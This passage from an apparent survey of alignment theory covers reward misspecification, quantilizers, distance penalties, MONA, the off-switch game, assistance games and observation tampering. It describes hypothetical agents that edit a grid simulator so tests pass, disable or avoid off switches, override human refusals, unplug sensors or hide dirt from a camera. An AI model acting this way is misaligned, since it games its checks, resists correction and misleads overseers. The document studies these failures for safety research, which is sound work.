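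Cross and colleagues also address Neth's objection by considering measures that respond to every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose the designers value a state at 2a + b, the agent values it at a + 2b, and the budget allows a + b to reach 10. The agent puts everything into b, which is worth 10 to the designers, while putting everything into a would be worth 20. No measure that increases with both attributes can lead to a worse result here, because the agent will always use the full budget. In general, such a measure can lead to nothing worse than the worst state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. That state can still be bad. In their restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

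These theorems all prove that catastrophic measures exist, but they don't prove that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that their spike is not a natural function, and they expect the most natural measures that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need a prior that assigns a probability to each measure training might produce. Training seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The theorems also concern unlimited optimisation. An agent that tried only 1,000 states at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding a single bad state among a million.

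### How much information a safe measure needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to tell an agent to make a measure safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed measure.

To define a catastrophe, they compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen measure rearranges the world into something that scores well on it, and people would probably find the result terrible. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v somewhere between these two levels. A measure that keeps the agent above the threshold must then contain at least this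 many bits of information about R\*:

bits ≥ D(v‖w)/p, where D(v‖w) = v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))

Here w is the average value of maximising the best randomly chosen measure, plus half its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect w to be close to zero. Each outcome has some chance of being attainable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these chances. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because picking one out takes more information. Dividing by p reflects the need for backup plans. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designers have to identify about a million of them.

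With v at 0.5, w at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one future of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such futures. If identifying one safe future took a terabyte, the same values of v and p would give about 500,000 terabytes. But D depends on how rare safe futures are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one future in a thousand were safe, ten bits would be enough to identify one. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on the belief that safe futures are astronomically rare.

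The theorem also assumes a prior in which the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar ones. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps when each action's result is certain and the agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none. Generalising within groups would help a good deal if the groups were broad. For example, a capable doctor can often bring about some outcome in the group "the patient lives", so p for that group is not tiny.

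Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut down equipment when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of cuts but raises the risk of a huge blackout. It also edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could patch either fault once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

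Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't directly cover most of today's AI systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Such a system may not be maximising any fixed objective, and they leave open the question of when it is safe.

### Suboptimal, harmful or catastrophic

The loss compares an agent with the best possible policy, so a useful agent can look bad. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt leaves the floor clean for 4 steps when the best plan gives 10, but its owner is still better off with it, because without a cleaner the floor would never have been clean. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about arguments for AI catastrophe. On some common definitions, it would be unsurprising if AI agents were misaligned to some degree, but an argument that they will permanently disempower humanity needs misalignment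 in a much stronger sense.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points to make this distinction. The baseline value is the expected return, on the intended measure, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that falls below it does harm. But a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so they need a second point to show how serious the harm is. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, these events are statistically independent of R\* and follow the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

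V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid with one good place and one bad place. People have already moved the state of the world close to the good place and continue to improve it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from later improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, because a random square is as likely to be near the bad place as the good one. No agent could score 10 or more. An agent that scores 9 helps, though it may be suboptimal, one that scores 7 does some harm, and one that scores 3.9 has removed half the value of what people have achieved and would go on to achieve.

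Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Players build cities from about 440 types of block. A program of about 12 Python symbols can fill a billion cells with random blocks, but it is very unlikely to produce a park or a building. It is just as unlikely to produce whatever the designer hates most, such as a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far above the worst case, which only an agent that set out to do harm would aim for. This fits the usual worry about AI, that people will lose what they care about as a by-product of some other goal.

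The argument is informal, and someone could invent a programming language in which a splendid city has a very short program. The scale also makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which may not be true where people are making things worse. Marklund and colleagues first used a different lower point, the value that results when a highly capable agent pursues an unrelated goal. Their information theorem relies on a point of this kind. They now consider it problematic because it depends on what such an agent would achieve, which is far from obvious.

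### Useful results from a poor measure

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. The agent chooses at random among the policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the intended measure, but its probabilities shift towards policies with high scores on R̂. A number λ sets the strength of the shift. If some of these policies are in fact better than others, then however few bits the designers can communicate, there is some measure and some λ above zero with which the agent does better on average than an uninformed choice.

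Suppose there are 1,000 such policies. Five hundred are useful, worth 1 point and scored 1, and 499 are useless, worth 0 and scored 0. The last is disastrous, worth −10, but R̂ scores it 2. In this scheme, each policy's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score).

| λ | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of the disaster | Average on R\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.69 |
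| 2 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 92% | 3.7% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | −1.5 |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | −9.8 |

A little optimisation helps because there are many useful policies and only one disaster. Stronger optimisation eventually favours the disaster because the disaster has the highest score. The designers have to choose λ without seeing the last column, and they can't work out from the theorem which λ to use or how much they will gain.

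### Quantilizers

Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016, and they give a guarantee that holds even if designers don't know what is wrong with R̂. Cross and colleagues suggest them as an alternative to maximising agents. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, usually ordinary human behaviour, that assigns a probability to every plan. It ranks the plans by R̂, keeps the best-scoring plans whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability.

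This makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If q is 0.01, a disaster's probability can rise from 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000, even if it has the highest R̂ score and a maximiser would therefore always choose it.

The same limit applies to excellent plans, so one that the base policy would choose once in 10,000 times gets a probability of at most 1%. Designers can lower q to find better plans, but the limit on disasters rises in proportion. Risk also builds up over many uses. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is 63%, compared with 1% under the base policy.

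The guarantee also requires the agent to quantilize whole plans, not separate actions. Suppose a disaster takes three actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Under the base policy, the disaster has a probability of 1 in a billion, and an agent that quantilizes whole plans with q at 0.01 raises this to at most 1 in 10 million. If the agent quantilizes each action separately, each can become 10% likely, and the probability of disaster can rise to 1 in 1,000. The guarantee is also relative to the base policy, so it gives little protection if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous.

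### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, who define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, also prove a limit on the harm from leaving it. They measure the distance between two policies by how often each visits every combination of state and action. Their measure, written χ², is the average of the ratio between the new policy's visits and the base policy's, taken over what the new policy does, minus 1. It is 0 if the two behave identically. If the new policy does only things that the base policy does 1% of the time, it is 99. With returns expressed as averages per step, they prove that

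(J\*(π) − J\*(base))/σ\* ≥ (1/r) × [(Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(base))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and σ\* and σ̂ are their standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the specified return by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the intended return must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the theorem guarantees only that the intended return falls by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The designers can therefore train an agent on R̂ minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is stronger.

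Developers of language models already penalise distance from a base model, but they usually measure it with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give a similar guarantee when an agent acts over many steps, because small changes in its actions can lead to very different states. They compared the methods in five environments. Higher numbers are better in every row of the table.

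| Environment | Base policy | R̂ alone | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

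The language model gives a single response, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits, and only the choice between KL and χ² matters.

The penalty on visits beat the base policy in every case and prevented the collapse that came from training on R̂ alone. In the traffic and glucose simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on R\* would have brought, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. An agent that stays close to what people already do can't discover a much better response to a pandemic. The results for every penalty are also optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at its best strength, which designers who don't know R\* would have to guess. Designers also have to estimate r, and the theorem doesn't cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

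### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to penalise the agent for changes that its task doesn't require. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this works perfectly if the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its current level and R̂ values the others correctly. Any gain on R̂ is then a real gain. In the factory, the robot could not take money from maintenance, so it could raise output only by using idle resources.

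Nobody has a list of the omitted attributes, or the designers would have included them. Researchers therefore try to limit the agent's changes to the world as a whole. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes the usual method, which is to penalise the difference between the world and how it would be if the agent did nothing. A robot with such a penalty might walk round a flower bed that its designers never mentioned. But the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. If a medical robot saves a patient, everything the patient does afterwards counts as a difference. A heavy penalty would therefore discourage the rescue, but lowering it may leave things like the flower bed unprotected.

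Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot can do better if people replace its measure regularly. Suppose the robot preserves whatever the current measure omits. At each stage, people give it a measure covering only the two attributes that matter most and least to them at that point, relative to the resources each requires. The robot shifts resources from the one that matters least to the one that matters most, and under their assumptions the process converges on the best possible state. People must keep attending to the robot, and it must change the world slowly enough for them to react, as Wiener had earlier required. It also must not stop them from changing its measure.

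### Rewarding conduct instead of outcomes

The information theorem concerns measures that score outcomes, so designers may prefer to score the agent's actions instead. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological and give the example of training an AI system to imitate human actions. Their theorem doesn't show that these objectives are safe. But catastrophe in their model comes from searching all possible outcomes for the one with the highest score, and that cause doesn't apply directly when the measure scores actions.

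MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, applies this idea to agents that work in many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it, even if nobody understands why they helped. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for each step only through that step's immediate reward and the approval of an evaluator, who looks ahead and judges whether the step looks like a sensible part of a good plan. Later results do not change the reward for the step.

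With MONA, the step in which the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt would get no credit for the points earned later by collecting that dirt again, and an evaluator who saw dirt fall onto a clean floor would not approve. The evaluator only has to see that one necessary step looks pointless or wrong, without foreseeing the whole trick.

An evaluator can also mistake a good step for a bad one. Commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, and an evaluator who did the same would have trained the program not to play it. Marklund and colleagues observe that the promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do. Designers can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they can't judge each step of a cure they don't understand. An agent trained on approval can still work faster and more reliably than its evaluator, but it has little incentive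 to find a plan that the evaluator would not recognise as good.

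## When the agent is uncertain about the measure

Training an agent on approval keeps people involved by requiring an evaluator at every step, but designers can also do this by leaving the agent unsure what they want. They give it a probability distribution over measures that might be the intended measure R\*, instead of a single specified measure R̂ that it treats as correct. They hope that an agent in doubt will look for more evidence before it does something drastic. Whether it does depends on what evidence it can get and how it interprets that evidence.

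### Why uncertainty alone adds no caution

A robot can reach a house by a 10-minute path or by a 7-minute route through the garden that tramples 3 flowers. It doesn't know what a flower is worth to the owner, so it assigns a 90% probability to 0.1 minutes and a 10% probability to 5 minutes. Adding the value of the flowers to the travel time gives the garden route a total of either 7.3 or 22 minutes, and 8.77 on average. That is less than 10, so a robot that minimises the expected total goes through the garden. A robot that was certain of the average value, 0.59 minutes per flower, would do the same.

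Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that this holds in any Markov decision process if the agent cannot learn more about its reward function. Return is a sum of rewards, so averaging a policy's return over the possible measures gives the same number as scoring the policy on the average measure:

P(R₁)J₁(π) + P(R₂)J₂(π) + … = J_avg(π), where R_avg = P(R₁)R₁ + P(R₂)R₂ + …

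The agent is in effect maximising a single fixed measure, R_avg, and that measure can be as wrong as any other.

If the robot can ask how much the flowers matter, it takes the garden when they matter little and the path when they matter a lot, for an average loss of 0.9 × 7.3 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.57. The answer saves 1.2 minutes on average, so the robot should ask if asking takes less time than that. A robot certain of 0.59 would see no value in the answer.

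### Inverse reward design

When nobody is available to ask, designers can build the agent to avoid risk. This is one use of inverse reward design, a method from 2017 in which the agent treats R̂ as evidence about R\*. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as Bayesian inference from the specified measure and the setting in which designers developed it:

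P(R\* | R̂) ∝ P(R\*) × P(R̂ | R\*)

The last term is high if an agent that maximised R̂ in the development setting would have done well on R\*. The agent thus assumes that its designers chose a measure that worked where they tried it.

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls the example of a robot that meets lava on the way to its goal after training in places without any. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so R̂ gives the robot no evidence about that value, and its prior probabilities for it don't change. Suppose an ordinary step scores −1 and the robot thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A direct route has three ordinary steps and one lava square, and a detour has eight ordinary steps. The direct route scores −3 on average and the detour scores −8, so a robot that maximises its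 average score crosses the lava. A robot that maximises its worst-case score takes the detour, because the direct route could score −13.

The same rule would keep the robot off a harmless new bridge if any measure on its list penalised bridges. It also gives little protection against faults that the designers could have seen but missed. For example, if they tested the vacuum cleaner's measure only on a machine too simple to discover dumping, the assumption that R̂ worked well in development would be false.

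### The off-switch game

An agent told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once somebody switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether uncertainty about the measure can remove this incentive. Their model is a small assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. Assistance games are also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

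A robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human, who knows U, to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and the human always judges rightly.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
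- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the bad action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values of U. The advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit of the good cases (6 here) and the expected harm of the bad ones (8).

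The proof requires the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A human who makes mistakes falls somewhere between lightning and perfect judgement. If she errs with probability e, whichever case she faces, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This stays above 0 while e is below about 0.43. If the good case instead has probability 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot waits only while e is below about 0.095. Sometimes a robot should not wait at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red button.

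Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful to the human, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Which mistakes end deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis of fallible humans assumes that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. They treat a person who errs as a rational one whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed, and find that five numbers are enough:

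value of waiting = p × r₊ × gain − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × loss

Here p is the probability that the action is good, gain is its average value when good, and loss is the average harm when it is bad. The human judges rightly with probability r₊ when the action is good and r₋ when it is bad. (Their theorem prints r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋, and the proof is correct.) Rearranging shows that waiting beats acting when

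(1 − p) × r₋ × loss > p × (1 − r₊) × gain

so the harm that the human rightly prevents has to exceed the benefit that she wrongly blocks.

The two kinds of mistake therefore affect a confident robot's choice very differently. Suppose the robot gives the good case a probability of 0.95. A strict human who stops every bad action but also refuses 11% of the good ones makes waiting worth about 8.46, which is less than acting, so the robot acts without her. A careless human who approves every good action and 90% of the bad ones makes waiting worth 8.6, which is more than acting, so the robot waits. Wrong approvals leave the robot no worse off than acting, since it would have gone ahead anyway. Designers who want a working off switch would probably prefer the strict human.

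### Deference that runs out

The robot also becomes less willing to wait as it learns. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 while the probability of the good case varies.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, if the human errs 1% of the time | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 5.86 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7.88 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.40 | 9.5% |
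| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.80 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.89 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the robot overrides a human who is right 99 times in 100. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned all it can about people's preferences no longer has a reason to listen to them.

A robot with accurate beliefs is right to act in that row. If 999 actions in 1,000 are good, a refusal from this human is more often a mistake than a warning. But this means the off switch is a safeguard only if the robot's beliefs are accurate, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot's beliefs are wrong.

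Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Errors the agent does not know about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what a programming error can do to such an agent. A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI system can choose a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, which would make the system value the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so the faulty system takes the risk whatever the human recommends and however unsure it is about θ. The human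 then loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The other cases can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to play.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to do better by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the game is worth 0.9 to the human. But when Carey lets the system avoid the states where the button works, the faulty version does so.

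Carey says that a wrong prior leads to the same problem, which we can confirm with the off-switch game. If the robot gives the −20 case zero probability, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so the robot acts if it thinks the human could make any mistake. Under Bayes' rule, no number of refusals can raise a probability from 0, so the robot will attribute every refusal to human error.

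Carey argues that a designer who chose a broader prior would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He prefers a guarantee that relies on one small module that engineers can verify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly uses a small, fixed set of utilities meant to guarantee that an agent accepts shutdown.

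*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an agent that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to build reliably. For example, the CoinRun agent's designers rewarded it for reaching a coin, but it learned to move right instead. A robot that isn't trying to maximise U has no reason to consult the human about U.

### Agents that decline to learn

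Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the result can fail even for agents that want what people want. Waiting in the off-switch game resembles gathering free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but his theorem only covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent may have reason to doubt that it will update correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can also prefer not to know, because evidence might mislead it. The risk aversion that makes an agent avoid unfamiliar lava may therefore also make it less willing to ask about the lava.

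In the other argument, Neth grants all of Good's assumptions but allows the human's signal to be wrong. A robot called Rob thinks that booking a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if the answer he gets always matches her preference. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, the expected value of asking is 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. The answer could be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, or because she lies or deceives herself.

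Rob would still be happy to hear her answer if he could ignore it afterwards. An agent can value learning from a human but refuse to defer to them, because deferring also commits it to the human's choice.

The 1.2% threshold depends on when Alice makes her mistakes. Neth assumes she is as likely to wrongly refuse a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If her mistakes instead become rarer as the stakes rise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, Rob keeps asking her as long as she is wrong less than about 8% of the time. The higher threshold helps when mistakes come from inattention, but not when people misreport their preferences on important matters, as they may if they have something to gain.

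Neth considers the reply that Rob is right not to defer to unreliable signals. He answers that this is reassuring only if Rob has a sensible prior. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a reward function correctly, and specifying a prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. He also thinks a few failures could be disastrous, for example if a machine carries out a plan against climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. His argument refutes the guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real agents would refuse to defer.

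*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether U exists. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, a person may have no single utility function, and a distribution over utility functions can't express that possibility. In the hotel case, Alice might refuse because she can't compare the comfort with the expense, and Rob would wrongly conclude that the booking had negative value to her. Hidden information is a separate problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown when the two know different things.

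### Assistance games beyond one decision

Larger assistance games last for many steps, and the person can use some of those steps to teach the robot. In a block-building task, two first moves may be equally good for the tower she wants, while only one rules out the other towers. If she knows the robot is watching, she should choose that one. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that teaching this way can be much more efficient than having the robot imitate her.

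In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note that exact solutions are intractable in general, but they identify a class of games in which an informative first action resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step. They tested their method on a simple block-building example.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both get the same reward. If there are 10 possible preferences and each player has 10 actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies to choose from. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about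 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which few people would do. It also requires that the assistant's actions do not change her preferences, so it would not cover recommendation systems if, as critics claim, they change what people want.

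*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant built on a language model that looks one step ahead instead of computing an exact solution. REVOIR keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants. To evaluate a question, it simulates the answers the user might give, revises the weights after each, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, as the robot in the garden should.

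On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered first and let them correct it. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt like this, and they asked for less clarification when they reasoned more.

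These results suggest that the theory is useful in practice, though language models played the users. The tasks also carried little danger. Acting first and accepting corrections later is sensible when answering a trivia question, but it would be reckless when running a command that deletes files. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' formulation, the reward for the final outcome is never negative, so the assistant takes serious harm into account only if somebody has included it in the penalty for a wrong action.

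### Wrong models of people

All these methods need an accurate model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that when a person uses her actions as a code to tell a robot what she has learned, the two can perform optimally, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) list the three usual models of how behaviour depends on reward. The first assumes people act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably they choose well. The third assumes they balance reward against keeping their behaviour random. Real people are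 far more complicated, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anybody could build a completely correct model, except perhaps in narrow domains.

They therefore ask which errors are harmless. Let f be the observer's model, which predicts behaviour from a reward function, and let g be the rule that people really follow. The observer sees g(R\*), the behaviour produced by the true reward function R\*, and infers a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to this error if R′ is always equivalent to R\*. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order or, on a weaker standard, if they have the same best policies.

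An observer can misjudge β, which measures how careful people are, and still rank policies correctly. If he assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, he infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

If a person's choices are systematically biased, more data can make an observer more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose a person values salad 1 point above cake on reflection, but picks cake 73% of the time when offered both. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β at 1 will infer that she values cake 1 point above salad, since that would produce the same choices. If he starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, then after ten meals, seven of them cake, he puts the odds at about 55 to 1 that she prefers cake. After 100 meals, 73 of them cake, the odds are about 10²⁰ to 1. A robot with his beliefs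 would treat "no cake, please" as a mistake.

Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives a more serious version in which a user wants to be free of an addiction but rewards the assistant in the moment for feeding it. She also describes a study in which training on human feedback made a model look better to its evaluators while its real performance fell. She thinks developers make matters worse by reducing the feedback to a single reward function. If people like answers with a few emojis, the feedback doesn't show whether they would like a hundred, and a model that kept a full distribution over reward functions would remain uncertain. A distribution helps with such accidental correlations and with the lava, but not with systematically biased feedback.

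She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it couldn't recognise that anybody cared about it. A modern language model can, if asked. She thinks the difficulty is turning that ability into a training objective, since the same model may reverse its answer to a moral question when the prompt no longer asks for an explanation.

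## When the agent or its evaluator cannot see the whole state

People can give misleading feedback even when they know what they want and judge without bias, because they may not have seen what the agent did. The agent may not see everything either, although the basic Markov decision process assumes that it always sees the full current state.

### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability O(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. The agent receives an observation instead of the state. One observation may fit many states, so the agent has to base its actions on everything it has observed and done so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents in these terms. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent observes the current page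 and its instructions, and chooses its next search or click based on these and all the earlier pages and clicks.

An agent can summarise its history as a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state. After it takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states s gives the predicted probability of each new state s′. The factor O(o | s′) then raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely.

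Suppose a cleaning robot gives a 20% probability to dirt under the sofa, and a clean floor there has a one in eight chance of getting dirty overnight. By morning the probability of dirt is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The robot has a sensor that beeps 80% of the time over a dirty floor and 10% of the time over a clean one. If it beeps, the probability of dirt rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

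and if it stays silent, the probability falls to 0.09. The belief state contains everything in the history that helps to predict what comes next, so a planner can treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary MDP. Exact beliefs are impractical when there are many possible states, and language-model agents generally work from the text of their history instead.

### Two gaps

An agent makes mistakes because of what it can't see, but this gives it no reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the robot's measure gives 1 point if the floor under the sofa is really clean. Before using the sensor, the robot expects 0.7 points. A beep would lower that estimate and silence would raise it, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.7. The robot therefore can't expect to gain by avoiding a reading, though it can gain by taking one if the result helps it decide whether to clean there.

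Now suppose the evaluator can't see under the sofa either, and gives the robot 1 point whenever the sensor is silent. A working sensor is silent 69% of the time. If the robot unplugs the sensor, it is certain to get the point, though the chance of dirt is still 30%.

Whenever a measure is defined on observations, an agent can raise its score either by changing the state, which then changes the observation, or by changing the observation alone. It will do whichever is easier. Reward tampering can work by changing the observation alone, but an agent can also do this while leaving all the equipment intact, by moving something out of the camera's view. Giving the agent better sensors doesn't help, because the evaluator sees no more than before and the agent may become better at exploiting what the evaluator misses.

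### Dirt under the rug

A robot has 10 minutes to deal with 10 units of dirt. Vacuuming a unit takes 2 minutes, and sweeping one under the rug takes 1. A ceiling camera gives a point for every unit that disappears from view, but the owner wants the dirt removed.

| Plan | Points from the camera | Units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum throughout | 5 | 5 |
| Vacuum 2 units, sweep 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Sweep throughout | 10 | 0 |

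The owner might respond by looking under the rug now and then. If she lifts it with probability p and takes off c points for each unit she finds, a swept unit is worth 1 − pc on average. Vacuuming throughout then beats sweeping throughout only if

5 > 10(1 − pc), that is, if pc > 0.5

If c is 1, so that discovery only cancels the point, she has to lift the rug on more than half of all shifts. If she lifts it on one shift in 20, c has to be more than 10.

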